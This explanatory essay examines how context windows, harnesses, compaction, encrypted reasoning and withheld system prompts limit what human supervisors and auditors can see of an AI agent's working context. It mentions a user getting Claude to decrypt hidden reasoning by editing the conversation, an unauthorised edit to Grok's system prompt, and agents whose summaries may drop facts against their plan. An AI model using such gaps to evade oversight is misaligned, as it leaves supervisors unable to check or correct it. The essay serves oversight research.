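# Why people supervising a language model cannot easily see its context window, and what this costs oversight

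## What is in a context window, and how does it differ from what a supervisor sees?

A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of text and produces a continuation of it, one small piece at a time. Companies increasingly run these models as agents. An agent can request that a command be run, a file opened or a web page loaded, receive the result as more text, and continue this way for hours. It normally has a supervisor, a person responsible for its conduct while it runs, such as an engineer who watches it work or a manager who approves its riskier actions. An auditor examines the agent's conduct afterwards.

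The model's next output depends on the numerical weights its developer fixed in training, the text it receives, and some randomness in how the software picks each word. A supervisor can do little with billions of weights, but the text looks much more useful because most of it is in ordinary language or code. However, what the supervisor sees on the screen usually differs from that text in ways that matter.

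### Tokens and window sizes

Models process text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates a token to about four characters, and 100 tokens to about 60 to 80 English words. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.33 tokens per English word, which falls within that range. These conversions are rough because the count depends on the text and on how the model splits it.

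The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at one step. The limit may come from the model itself or, as Belcak and colleagues note, from how a provider serves it, so one model can have several windows. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 500,000 tokens in ordinary chat, up to 1 million in the coding tool Claude Code, and 200,000 in Claude Cowork. The model's output also uses up the window, and Anthropic counts everything the model generates in a turn, including its reasoning.

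The leading developers have converged on context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives that figure for Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic gives the same figure for the newer Fable 5.2 on its support page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google lists an input limit of 1,048,576 tokens for its Gemini 3.x Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite models.

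Two of these companies have since released newer flagships. OpenAI announced one in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on October 13, 2026. The figures for both are less certain because they come from third parties. The software directory TrustList repeats OpenAI's earlier numbers for GPT-6.2 Astra, and AI Toolbox gives 1,048,576 tokens for the Gemini 4 models.

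Belcak and colleagues put *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens, so a million-token window can hold the whole novel with about a quarter of the space left.

### The harness and the agent loop

The harness is the software around the model that turns a text predictor into an agent. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, writes that it determines what text the model receives, which tools the model can use, and how the work continues.

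At each step the harness assembles a request. The request begins with the system prompt (fixed instructions from the developer or the operator) and the tool definitions, which describe in text what each tool does and how to call it. Then come the messages so far, the results of earlier tool calls, any documents retrieved by search, notes from memory files and, in many products, the model's reasoning from earlier steps. The model produces its output, which may include a tool call. If it does, the harness runs the tool and includes the result in the next request. The minimal harnesses that Belcak and colleagues used for their experiments do little more than this. The task goes in the first message, the model issues one shell command at a time, and the harness appends each command and its result to the conversation.

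The context window is the model's only record of the session. The model's weights do not change between steps, and nothing carries over from one request to the next except what the harness includes. If a supervisor's message from an hour ago is missing from the request, the model generates its next output without access to that message.

Agents can work around this by writing notes to a file and reading them later. For this reason Manheim, in *Context on Context*, calls the agent's environment a "latent future context window". The notes have no effect until the harness loads them. Manheim also points out that if agents share files and one edits a file that another has already loaded, the second agent's context still contains the old text. A supervisor who then opens the file sees the new version, while the second agent is still working from the old one.

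### A worked session

Some round numbers make the later problems easier to follow. Take a hypothetical coding agent with a 200,000-token window, which is small for late 2026, though Anthropic still applies that size to some models and products. The fixed instructions and tool definitions take 15,000 tokens. Each step adds 2,500 tokens: a little reasoning, a command, and whatever the command printed. After *n* steps the context therefore holds

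15,000 + 2,500 × *n* tokens.

The harness is set to compact the context when it reaches 90% of the window, or 180,000 tokens. Compaction replaces older material with something shorter, here a summary that a model writes. The session reaches the threshold after 66 steps, and the harness replaces the 165,000 tokens of accumulated history with a summary of 2,000 tokens, about 1.2% of the length. Step 67 starts with 17,000 tokens of context, which are the original 15,000 plus the summary.

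| Point in the session | History the agent has produced (tokens) | Text the model receives next (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 15,000 |
| After step 20 | 50,000 | 65,000 |
| After step 66, before compaction | 165,000 | 180,000 |
| After step 66, after compaction | 165,000 | 17,000 |
| After step 100 | 250,000 | 102,000 |

Real sessions grow much less evenly than this, since one search result can use up 20,000 tokens and the next command 50, but the overall pattern is the same. Just before the compaction, the context holds about 135,000 words, nearly three times the length of *The Great Gatsby*. A very patient supervisor could still know everything in it by reading each addition (some 1,900 words a step), because until then the harness only adds text. After step 66, reading the additions is no longer enough, because the compaction has replaced old text with a summary that the supervisor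 has not seen.

Each request contains the entire context again, so the model processes about 6.35 million input tokens over the first 66 steps, even though the context never exceeds 180,000. To avoid repeating the work, providers store the internal results of processing earlier tokens in a KV cache (for "keys" and "values") and reuse them as long as the start of the request stays the same. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $0.20 per million cached tokens, against $8 for uncached ones. At the Fable prices, the input for the 66 steps would cost about $51 without a cache and under $3 with one, excluding any charge for writing to the cache.

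The model computes the KV cache from the same text, so the cache is not a second memory of the session, and it consists of numbers that a supervisor cannot read. It affects supervision indirectly, because a long cache is expensive to work with. Belcak and colleagues measured three open-weight models on rented hardware and found that each output token cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. Operators thus have a financial reason to shorten the context well before the window is full.

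### Four things that people confuse

When someone asks what the model "saw", the answer could describe the interface view, the transcript, the active context, or the part of the active context that affected the output. These can differ widely within a single session.

The interface view is what the product displays: a chat, a terminal, a list of changed files. It commonly leaves out the system prompt and the tool definitions, and it may fold away tool results or reasoning. It can also contain things that never reached the model, such as a progress bar. Chat products show how misleading a complete-looking screen can be. When a conversation with Claude nears the limit of the window, Anthropic explains, Claude summarises the earlier messages, while the full chat history remains stored. So a user can scroll up to the first message and read it word for word, when what the model has is a summary.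 (Anthropic adds that Claude can still refer to the stored history. Presumably that means looking something up, in which case the old text counts again only once it is back in the context.)

The transcript is the stored record of the session's messages, tool calls and results. It is usually fuller than the interface view, and auditors mostly work from it. But the model may not have had all the text in the transcript. Lewis built a harness, Yuj, that keeps the complete record but deliberately shortens older tool results in the model's "working view" as the window fills. In one run, on a bug in the web framework Django, a tool returned 26,684 characters, and the harness saved them all. Later in the run, it was passing the model 512 characters of that result, less than 2%, with the beginning and end on either side of a marker for the omission. Someone reading the saved record would see the full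 result and could easily conclude that the model had it throughout the run.

The active context is the exact text that the harness gives the model at a particular step. In the worked session, the active contexts at steps 66 and 67 have little in common beyond the fixed instructions. Each active context also belongs to a particular model call, so a single session can have many at once. An agent can launch subagents, and as Manheim describes, each works from its own context, which may overlap only partly with the others'.

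Developers who call a model directly get one clue that the context has changed, because Anthropic reports with every response how many tokens the request used. In the worked session, that number would fall from almost 180,000 to just over 17,000 between one step and the next. A developer who noticed the drop could infer that a compaction had happened, but not which sentences it had removed.

Much of a long active context may have very little effect on the output. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the whole sequence before it, and a passage affects the output to the extent that deleting or altering it would shift those probabilities. Manheim recalls that earlier long-context models got "lost in the middle", so the extra context improved them less than people had hoped. The part of the context that affects the output has no sharp boundary, and no log file contains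 it. Researchers have to estimate it, either by changing the text and running the model again or by taking measurements inside the model.

Confusing these leads to predictable errors. A supervisor who mistakes the transcript for the active context will overestimate what information the model had, and one who assumes that everything in the active context mattered will overestimate what the model used. The interface view can mislead in both directions at once, since it may still show messages that the harness has dropped while hiding instructions that are in force.

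### Why the supervisor needs the active context

One reason to know what is in the window is to predict what the model will do, since the same model can behave quite differently on the same task when the harness gives it different context. Lewis gave one model 169 software-repair tasks twice, both times with a window of only 20,480 tokens. The model solved 43 tasks when given the full history in time order and 72 when older tool results were shortened.

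The experiment does not isolate the effect of the shortened view, because the second configuration also included a detector that told the model to stop repeating itself and safeguards against common command errors. Runs in the first configuration also ended as soon as the window was full, which suggests that much of the gain came from having room to continue. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the two configurations performed about equally well. Lewis also developed the harness being tested. Even so, a supervisor who knew the model and the task but nothing about the harness could not have predicted which of the two results would occur.

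Deciding whether to approve an action is even harder. Suppose at step 70 of the worked session the agent asks for permission to delete a directory of old test data. The supervisor sees the command and a sentence of justification. The deletion may not be safe, because a file listing from step 12 showed that another project uses the same directory. The supervisor may well remember that listing and assume the agent's request takes it into account. But the model now has only what the summary kept from step 12, which could be nothing.

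The same difficulty is greater when an auditor tries to explain an action afterwards. Suppose the supervisor typed "ask before deleting" at step 3, and at step 80 the agent deletes something without asking. The transcript contains the instruction whether or not it was still in the active context at step 80, so the auditor cannot tell from the transcript whether the model failed to follow a rule it had or the summary had left the rule out. In the first case the fault lies with the model, and in the second the compaction needs repair.

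## Which parts of the context are withheld from the supervisor?

To settle what the model had at step 80, the auditor would need the active context from that step, and often nobody outside the company that runs the model could produce it in full. The user, the company that deploys the agent (the operator), and the company that runs the model (the provider) each have some access. The provider's systems process every part of the context in usable form, but most supervisors are users or employees of the operator and see much less.

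| Part of the active context | What the user sees | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's system prompt | Rarely anything | All of it |
| Text the provider adds | Rarely anything | Usually only the setting behind it |
| Tool definitions | Rarely anything | All, if it kept its own copy |
| Memories from earlier sessions | Often the stored list | Depends on who runs the memory feature |
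| Tool results | Often folded away | All |
| Subagents' contexts | Often only a final report | All, if its harness saved them |
| Raw reasoning of closed models | At most a summary | At most a summary |
| History compacted by the provider | Rarely anything | A readable summary (Anthropic) or an encrypted item (OpenAI) |

Where a provider runs its own product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it is also the operator.

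### Instructions, tools and memories

Operators write the system prompt, so they can read it. Their customers almost never can, and many of their staff have never seen it. A manager who approves an agent's refunds may not know that the prompt sets a refund limit.

Even the operator does not see all the text at the top of a request. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the API (the interface through which developers call the model) writes the chosen effort level into the prompt. The blog post *What is reasoning* gives the wording for two models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's gpt-oss gets the line "Reasoning: low", while one program for running DeepSeek adds a paragraph that begins with a demand for an "absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted". Customers of a closed model know which effort level they chose, but they can't see the wording added to the prompt.

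Tool definitions also come from the operator, but they can become unreadable to a supervisor during a session. OpenAI lets a developer add a tool partway through a conversation. If OpenAI's servers later compact the history automatically, they store the tool's definition inside an encrypted item, where it survives further compactions. The agent can then call a tool that does not appear in the readable part of its current context, and a supervisor would have to find the original addition in the operator's own logs.

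Products with a memory feature insert notes from earlier sessions into new ones. ChatGPT keeps a list of saved memories that the user can read and delete, and since April 2025 it has also drawn more broadly on past chats. The list does not show which notes went into a particular request, and a supervisor who is not the account holder normally cannot see the list at all. If the agent follows a preference that someone expressed months ago, a supervisor reading the transcript may think the agent invented it.

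Folded tool results are the mildest case, since the supervisor can recover the text with a click or from a log file. The model may no longer have that text, as with Lewis's harness. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an option that has the provider clear old tool results before the prompt reaches Claude. Subagents are harder to follow. The main agent typically receives only each subagent's final report, and the interface shows that report or a progress line. The operator can read the rest if someone set the harness to save each subagent's session.

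### The Grok prompt

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people on the social network X who had asked about baseball and other unrelated topics. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then published Grok's prompts on GitHub and promised tighter review and round-the-clock monitoring. People noticed the edit within hours because the answers were so bizarre. An edit that only slanted Grok's answers on one subject could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

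Outsiders can compare versions of the published prompts and connect a new sentence with a change in behaviour, but they cannot confirm that the model receives the published text. Someone who bypasses review can also bypass publication, so the May 14 edit might never have appeared on GitHub. The published file also leaves out the rest of the context and the harness. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed a code update upstream of the model. The update had been live for 16 hours.

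Anthropic has published the main system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024. OpenAI and Google have not regularly published those of ChatGPT and the Gemini app, although the public code of their coding agents, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, includes the prompts. These are all the developers' own products, but an insurer that builds a claims agent on someone else's model decides for itself whether to publish the agent's prompt.

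### Raw reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate work before they answer, and all three leading developers withhold this text. OpenAI says it runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. It may be the most useful part of the context for a supervisor, because it is likely to contain the model's plan and doubts.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. No display setting now returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and the newer Claude models return it only if the customer requests it. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* describes session logs that contained a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. The signature is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer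 stores it and sends it back with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it for the model. Asking a recent Claude model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may result in a refusal.

Anthropic treats progress updates meant for people the same way. Several Claude models can write these updates between tool calls, describing what they just found and what they will do next. By default, the customer receives an empty field. A setting provides a summary instead, usually a sentence or two, while the full update stays in the model's context. According to Anthropic, these models write fewer updates at higher effort and in long chains of tool calls, which is when a supervisor would most want them.

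OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Its API reports how many reasoning tokens the model used but does not return them, except in encrypted form to customers who do not want OpenAI to store the session. Customers can request summaries, but these have not always arrived. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a developer reported a response from August 2025 with 12 empty summaries. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the company attaches an encrypted signature to every reasoning step in the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and supplies a readable summary only if the customer turns it on.

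A summary is much better than an empty field. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, and they may well do so, but customers cannot compare them with the originals. If the summarising model left out a passage in which the agent considered ignoring an instruction, customers could not tell from the response.

Hidden reasoning also accumulates in the context. Recent Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. If 500 of the 2,500 tokens added at each step of the worked session were reasoning, the context would contain 33,000 reasoning tokens by step 66, or 18% of the total. The operator would pay for these tokens but could not read them.

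Holding the encrypted blocks also doesn't guarantee that the model received them. If a session moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the API drops the earlier reasoning without returning an error. OpenAI partly solves this problem for its customers by including a field in each response that shows whether the model could use reasoning from all turns or only the current one.

### Compacted history

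When OpenAI's servers compact a conversation, they return an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and, according to OpenAI, is "not intended to be human-interpretable". Some of the old context can stay readable beside it. According to a passage of OpenAI's documentation that a user quoted in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, user messages stay word for word, while the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning all go into the encrypted item. If that is right, a rule that the supervisor typed at step 3 would remain visible. The file listing from step 12 would not, and neither the supervisor nor the operator could find out whether the item preserved any of it.

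Anthropic returns its summary as ordinary text. In an example from *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), a customer-service agent works through five support tickets, and the program prints each summary as it arrives. The first summary includes the tracking number that a customer had reported as invalid. The second, written two tickets later, leaves out the number and mentions only that one was "reported invalid". The agent had finished with that ticket, so the loss is harmless, but anyone reading the two summaries can see it. Anthropic's *Compaction* also gives the default instructions for the summary, which the operator can replace.

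In 2025, Google added a simpler form of compression to its Live API, which handles spoken and video conversations. This compression discards the oldest turns.

An operator who wants readable summaries can write them in its own harness. This is less attractive on Anthropic's newest models, where a check ties each block of reasoning to the exact text before it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* warns that if the operator's summariser keeps recent turns, the reasoning in those turns fails the check. Anthropic's on-demand compaction can preserve that reasoning.

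Unreadable items can also end up in safety evaluations. Inspect, the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lets an evaluator leave compaction to the provider, which produces what UK AISI's *Compaction* calls a "provider-specific representation". If the provider is OpenAI, the evaluator cannot read what the tested model was working from. Readable text may also not appear on screen. Agent Client Protocol's *Session compaction*, a proposed standard for connecting agents to interfaces, includes an optional field for an unencrypted summary that the interface can display.

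### The reasons for withholding

Anthropic's main argument for encrypting reasoning concerns distillation, which means training another model on a model's outputs. *Preserved thinking* describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and argues that the resulting models gain dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. It also discloses that users could get Claude to decrypt and print a block of reasoning by editing the conversation before it. The risk of distillation is a good reason to refuse raw reasoning in bulk, since a provider looking at API traffic cannot easily tell a worried operator from a distiller. It is a much weaker reason to hide compacted history, because Anthropic faces the same risk and still returns its summaries as text. Even if OpenAI's compaction item also contains reasoning, OpenAI could return a readable summary of everything else.

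Operators can justify hiding a good system prompt from the public as a trade secret, because it takes work to write and a competitor could copy it. That reason doesn't extend to the operator's own supervisors, who already work under the company's confidentiality rules. A user who has to answer for what an agent does under instructions she cannot read is a harder case. The operator could tell her which actions the prompt permits and forbids without showing her the rest.

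Anthropic points out that reasoning can contain private information, which encryption keeps hidden if a transcript leaks. But most of this information comes from messages and tool results in the same transcript, so encrypting the reasoning protects little of it. Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold memories. An employee's assistant might add a memory about her health to its context, and a manager with access to the full context would see it.

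The security argument depends on who is reading. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI advises developers who run its open-weight model not to show raw reasoning to end users, because it can include harmful content or reveal the operator's instructions. The developers themselves get the raw text, which OpenAI recommends for analysis and safety research. For its hosted models, OpenAI withholds the raw text from operators too.

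OpenAI gave the most interesting argument for hiding a model's reasoning from users in September 2024, when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. It wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which would work only if it did not train the reasoning to comply with policies or please users. It therefore preferred not to show users the unpolished reasoning, and it also cited competitive advantage. The worry is plausible, because a company whose customers read a model's raw reasoning has a reason to train the model to make that reasoning presentable. However, the harm comes from the training, so a supervisor who reads the reasoning does no damage unless her complaints affect how the model is trained.

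### Access for auditors

Giving a few auditors the access that the public lacks would answer most of these objections. A handful of people under confidentiality agreements cannot distil a model at industrial scale, and they put little pressure on its training. For example, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning. Anthropic also supplied full reasoning under an enterprise agreement, according to the blog post about Claude Code's logs.

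Auditing a customer's session is more complicated, because the auditor may need both the operator and the provider to cooperate. If the operator has a zero-retention agreement, the provider deletes its copy of the text, and the operator is left with encrypted blocks that it cannot read without the provider's key. Loading the transcript into the auditor's own account would not help, since on four recent Claude models the API drops any reasoning that comes from an unlinked account.

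Auditors also come too late to help a supervisor who has to decide at step 70 whether to allow a deletion. She needs to know whether the file listing from step 12 is still in the model's context. She could learn this from a readable summary of the compacted history, which would be of little use to someone trying to distill the model.

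## How is the context rewritten during a long task?

Compaction produces the readable summary that would help a supervisor at step 70, and most coding agents compact in much the same way. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) examines the public code of OpenAI's Codex and compares it with Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the open-source agent OpenCode.

### Compaction step by step

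Codex has a token threshold for each model, somewhat below the size of the context window. When a session crosses it, Codex sends the model the whole conversation so far, with a fixed prompt asking for a summary. It has to do this while the conversation still fits in the window, so that the model can read all of it. The summary then replaces the conversation.

The prompts differ between products. For example, Gemini CLI's prompt specifies a structured XML snapshot. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common result as a handoff summary covering progress, decisions, constraints and next steps.

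The harness determines which parts of the context are kept word for word. The system prompt and tool definitions normally are, since they go into every request. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's open-source harness NOOA also kept the initial instructions and the ten most recent events. If the worked session did this, counting each step as one event, the summary would replace only steps 1 to 56, and step 67 would start with 42,000 tokens instead of 17,000.

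Everything else leaves the active context. In an example from Tirmazi and colleagues, a user asks Codex to fix an error in a Python file. The agent reads the file, finds the problem on line 42, patches it and runs the tests, which print so much output that compaction starts. The agent may leave the bug unfixed if the summary keeps the patch but not the test failures, or lose track of the fix it had chosen if the summary keeps the failures but not the patch.

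The agent then continues until it reaches the threshold again, and the next compaction includes the old summary in its input. In the worked session, this second compaction would happen after step 132. If the second summary also had 2,000 tokens and gave equal weight to every token of its input, the first 66 steps would get about 24 tokens, or roughly one sentence. A decent summariser would do better by favouring what looks important. Still, Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

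An agent could avoid making summaries of summaries by rereading the full stored history each time. Tirmazi and colleagues calculated that, for an 800,000-token session with Claude Fable 5, reading the history would cost $8, and writing a 100,000-token summary would cost another $5 and take about 26 minutes. The agent would have to repeat this for every query, so deployed agents build on the last summary instead.

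### Cheaper ways to shorten the context

Several harnesses try a method that takes less compute before they summarise. Claude Code compresses large tool outputs, and OpenCode can clear the results of old tool calls. If old results were cleared in the worked session, the agent would still have the command that listed a directory at step 12, but not the listing. It could run the command again, but the directory may have changed.

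Harnesses can also drop reasoning blocks. Recent Claude and OpenAI models keep earlier reasoning by default, but *Context Language Models* (2026) describes chat services that strip it from the history even when the agent edits nothing else. The model then keeps its earlier conclusions but loses the arguments for them and any doubts it wrote down. In *MEMENTO* (2026), Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues trained small open models to replace each finished block of reasoning with a short note. In their training data, blocks averaged about 1,150 tokens and notes averaged 194.

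That training data also shows how hard such notes are to write. QwQ-32B produced the reasoning, and a version of GPT-5 wrote the notes, with instructions to capture everything later steps might need. A separate call to GPT-5 graded them out of 10, and only 28% of the first drafts reached the pass mark of 8. Many lacked a formula or an intermediate value. After feedback from the grader, 92% passed. Codex, however, continues from its first draft. An operator could also have the notes written by a smaller, cheaper model than the one doing the task, and that model would presumably leave out more.

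Some methods cut text without summarizing it. OpenAI's Assistants API could keep just the most recent messages, or drop messages from the middle until the rest fitted. LangChain, a library for building agents, has a function that can discard the oldest messages. Lewis's harness keeps the beginning and end of a long tool result. These fixed rules are crude because they cut text whether it is an important instruction or a progress bar, but anyone with the transcript and the rule can work out what remained in the model's context.

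Many agents also save the full history to a file, and some let the model search it. The file is very useful to an auditor but less dependable for the model, which needs a cue in its context to search it. If the summary omits the fact that another project uses the test-data directory, the model has no cue to look for it.

### Why a summary must lose something

Better prompts can reduce the loss but not eliminate it. Chai and colleagues give a short argument for this. Let *C*(*H*) be the summary of a history *H*. Because the summary holds less information than the history, there can be two different histories with the same summary:

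*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), where *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂.

Suppose the listing in *H*₁ shows that another project uses the test-data directory, the listing in *H*₂ does not, and both histories produce the summary line "listed test directories, found old data". From step 67 onwards the model receives identical text in both cases, so it is equally likely to propose the deletion. A supervisor who has only the summary can't tell the two histories apart either.

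With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*^165,000 possible histories of 165,000 tokens but only *V*^2,000 possible summaries of 2,000 tokens. Most of those histories would be gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber the summaries, so a summary can't preserve every difference between them. Most of these differences won't matter, and a good compactor drops those, but it has to choose what to drop before anyone knows what the later steps will need.

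Tirmazi and colleagues developed this idea into a theory of how long a summary has to be. They treat compaction as a game in which a "condenser" reads the history and writes a message of at most *B* bits. Then a question arrives, and an "interpreter" must answer it from the message alone. In a real agent, the condenser is the model call that writes the summary, and the interpreter is a later call that reads it.

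This game is equivalent to a problem that computer scientists have studied for decades, called one-way communication. Alice holds some data and Bob holds a question about it. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing the question, and Bob has to answer. The smallest summary that keeps the error rate below a given level is exactly as long as the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate below that level. This is because both problems consist of the same two functions, so known results about messages also apply to summaries.

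One of these results is discouraging for software security. An agent might record every outside package a program uses and later have to check whether any of them is on a list of vulnerable packages. If that list could name any package, a summary that supports this check needs roughly as much space as the original record. Allowing a fixed rate of errors saves little space.

The theory also compares free-form summaries with methods that can only keep or drop whole items. Suppose the question is which of 1,024 known items appeared in the history. A summary can use one bit per item, or 1,024 bits. A method that can only keep or drop whole items needs 10,240 bits, because all 1,024 might have appeared and each takes 10 bits to name. But this only proves that an efficient summary exists, and a language model may not find it.

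The theory covers a single compaction, which is the most favourable case because compacting again can only discard more. It does not cover an agent that can search an archive, or a questioner who reads the summary first and then asks about what it leaves out.

Tirmazi and colleagues then compared a commercial product with the theory. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's compaction endpoint summarise them. They explained in the prompt that the summary would be used only to check whether a given address was on the list. They asked 200 such questions, half about addresses on the list, and ran the test three times with different samples.

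The error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. With the full list still in the context, the model got 2% wrong, so the compaction must have caused the errors.

Each summary came to about 14,000 bits, or just under one bit per address. For a method that never overlooks a listed address, the lowest possible error rate on these questions, with *B* bits and *N* addresses, is

½ × 2^(−*B*/*N*),

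or about 26% for a summary of this size. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, would get about a third wrong. So the endpoint lost a lot more than it had to, even at that length. By the same formula, an error rate of 2% would take about 70,000 bits, roughly a hundredth of the size of the original list.

It is unclear whether a language model could decode such a compact record. Opus instead described the list in general terms, mentioning phishing pages, genealogy sites and a surprising amount about hockey and Quebec. It also wrote that it would get many answers wrong.

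This result comes from one model on one task, and an arbitrary list is about the hardest thing to summarise. The information a supervisor most wants to preserve is usually much shorter. Lack of space doesn't explain why a summary would leave out a three-word rule such as "Ask before deleting".

### False statements that persist

Summaries can also contain mistakes, which the agent then relies on. In a well-known case from 2025, Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built a harness in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon. According to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the harness summarised the history every 100 turns, cleared it, and kept the summaries in the context.

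In the 2004 remake of the game, the player has to bring tea to a thirsty guard to pass. Gemini was playing a version that didn't require this, but it still spent "many, many hours" on the tea, according to *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026).

The idea presumably came from training data about the remake, but summaries help explain how such an idea can last. Google calls it context poisoning when false information about the game gets into the agent's goals and summary. In a passage that Breunig quoted in an earlier article, Google wrote that this "can often take a very long time to undo". A false line in the summary looks like any other line to the model, and each new summary builds on the last one. Compaction has also removed the original events that might have contradicted the false line.

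As a partial remedy, the harness had a second instance of Gemini check for hallucinations every 25 turns. Such a check is most useful when it can compare a claim with something outside the summary, such as the game screen. Gemini 2.5 is an old model by now, and newer ones may well abandon a false goal sooner, but they also have to work from the summary they are given. In a coding session, the summary might list all the tests as passing when two had failed. A supervisor who watched those two tests fail would have no reason to suspect that the agent was now working as if they had passed, unless she read the summary.

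### When the model makes the cut

In most current products, the harness controls when the context is compacted, but some developers now leave this to the model. In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to take notes on what they read and then delete the original messages from their own context, leaving stubs in their place. Codex has an experimental mode that gives the model a tool for starting a fresh context window. In NOOA, the model picks a range of events and writes the summary that replaces them, while the harness archives the originals.

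In a November 2026 NVIDIA study, Devoto and colleagues tested how well four current models do this. The tasks were 90 questions about US federal finances, which required searching a large collection of documents, and 22 machine-learning competitions. They set context limits between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens. In one condition, the harness compacted the context when it reached 80% of the limit. In the other, the model could compact whenever it chose. It could see how full the context was, was told to consider compacting only from 85%, and got a warning near the limit.

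| Model | Tasks in which it compacted | Median reduction per compaction | Compactions it later reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42–53% | 3.7-fold | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 42–53% | 2.1-fold | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42–53% | 1.8-fold | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4% | 1.5-fold | 14% |

(The study gives the first figure as a range for the three models together. The 14% for Opus rests on very few compactions.)

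GPT-6.1 Sol benefited most from managing its own context. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it answered 56% of the finance questions this way, compared with 21% when the harness managed the context. The advantage shrank as the limit grew, and on the competitions it was small at every limit. Opus usually responded to the warning by giving its answer and stopping. The samples are small, and a tight limit only approximates a long session, so the rankings could easily change.

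The 4% for Opus depends heavily on one line in the instructions, the advice to wait until 85%. Without that line, Opus compacted regularly and early, with a median first cut at 16% of the 128,000-token limit, and Kimi's first cut at that limit fell from about 84% to 29%. Without the advice, Kimi and DeepSeek also scored about 8 points below the harness-driven baseline at limits of 128,000 tokens and above, so some of the early cuts probably removed material they needed.

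Cuts that the model chooses are harder for a supervisor to follow than automatic compaction, because they can come at any step and remove any stretch of the history. With automatic compaction, she can look up the harness's threshold and its rule for what stays. If the agent in the worked session made its first cut when its window was 16% full, the cut would come after step 7, when she would probably assume that the whole history was still there.

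The model she is supervising also writes the summary. It may leave out a fact that counts against its plan because the fact didn't seem relevant, without any intent to hide it. Devoto and colleagues measured scores and token use, so their results don't show how often this happens.

NOOA at least makes the cuts traceable. Each summary is labeled with the range of events it replaced, such as "3..17", and the originals remain in the archive. A supervisor with access to the summary and the archive could check a cut in a minute or two, if the interface showed her that it had happened.

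### What the cache keeps after a deletion

Deleted text may still affect the model if the cached states of later tokens remain in the KV cache, because the model computes each token's state from that token and everything before it.

Suppose the harness deletes the 2,500 tokens of step 12 when the session has reached step 60. The cached states for steps 1 to 11 are still correct, but those for steps 13 to 60, about 120,000 tokens, were computed from a context that included step 12. Correcting them exactly means recomputing them all, which is a lot of computation for removing 2,500 tokens. Standard serving software does this because it reuses the cache only up to the first change in the prompt.

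Researchers are therefore looking for ways to keep the later states. *Context Language Models* describes an approximate method that moves up to six unchanged passages, along with their old states, to their new positions. Devoto and colleagues tried a similar prototype on one open model, Qwen3.6-27B. The prototype reduced the computation needed to process each prompt by 4 to 15%, with no measurable change in accuracy.

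Deleted text can still have some influence on the model even when accuracy stays the same. The retained text "has observed a different causal history" from the one now in the prompt (*PatchKV*, 2026). A supervisor who read the entire active context would find no trace of step 12, yet the model would be working partly from states that depended on it. For commercial agents, this is an inference from the mechanism, and customers of a closed model have no obvious way to tell whether the provider reuses states like this.

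Kontonis and colleagues trained small open models to delete each block of reasoning after summarising it, but to keep the summary's cached states, which the models computed while the block was still present. On 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, a model based on Qwen3-8B got 66.1% right. When the researchers recomputed the states from the summaries alone, without changing how the model wrote the summaries, accuracy fell to 50.8%. Part of the drop may be because the model was trained with the original kind of states, and the lower figure comes from only eight attempts per problem.

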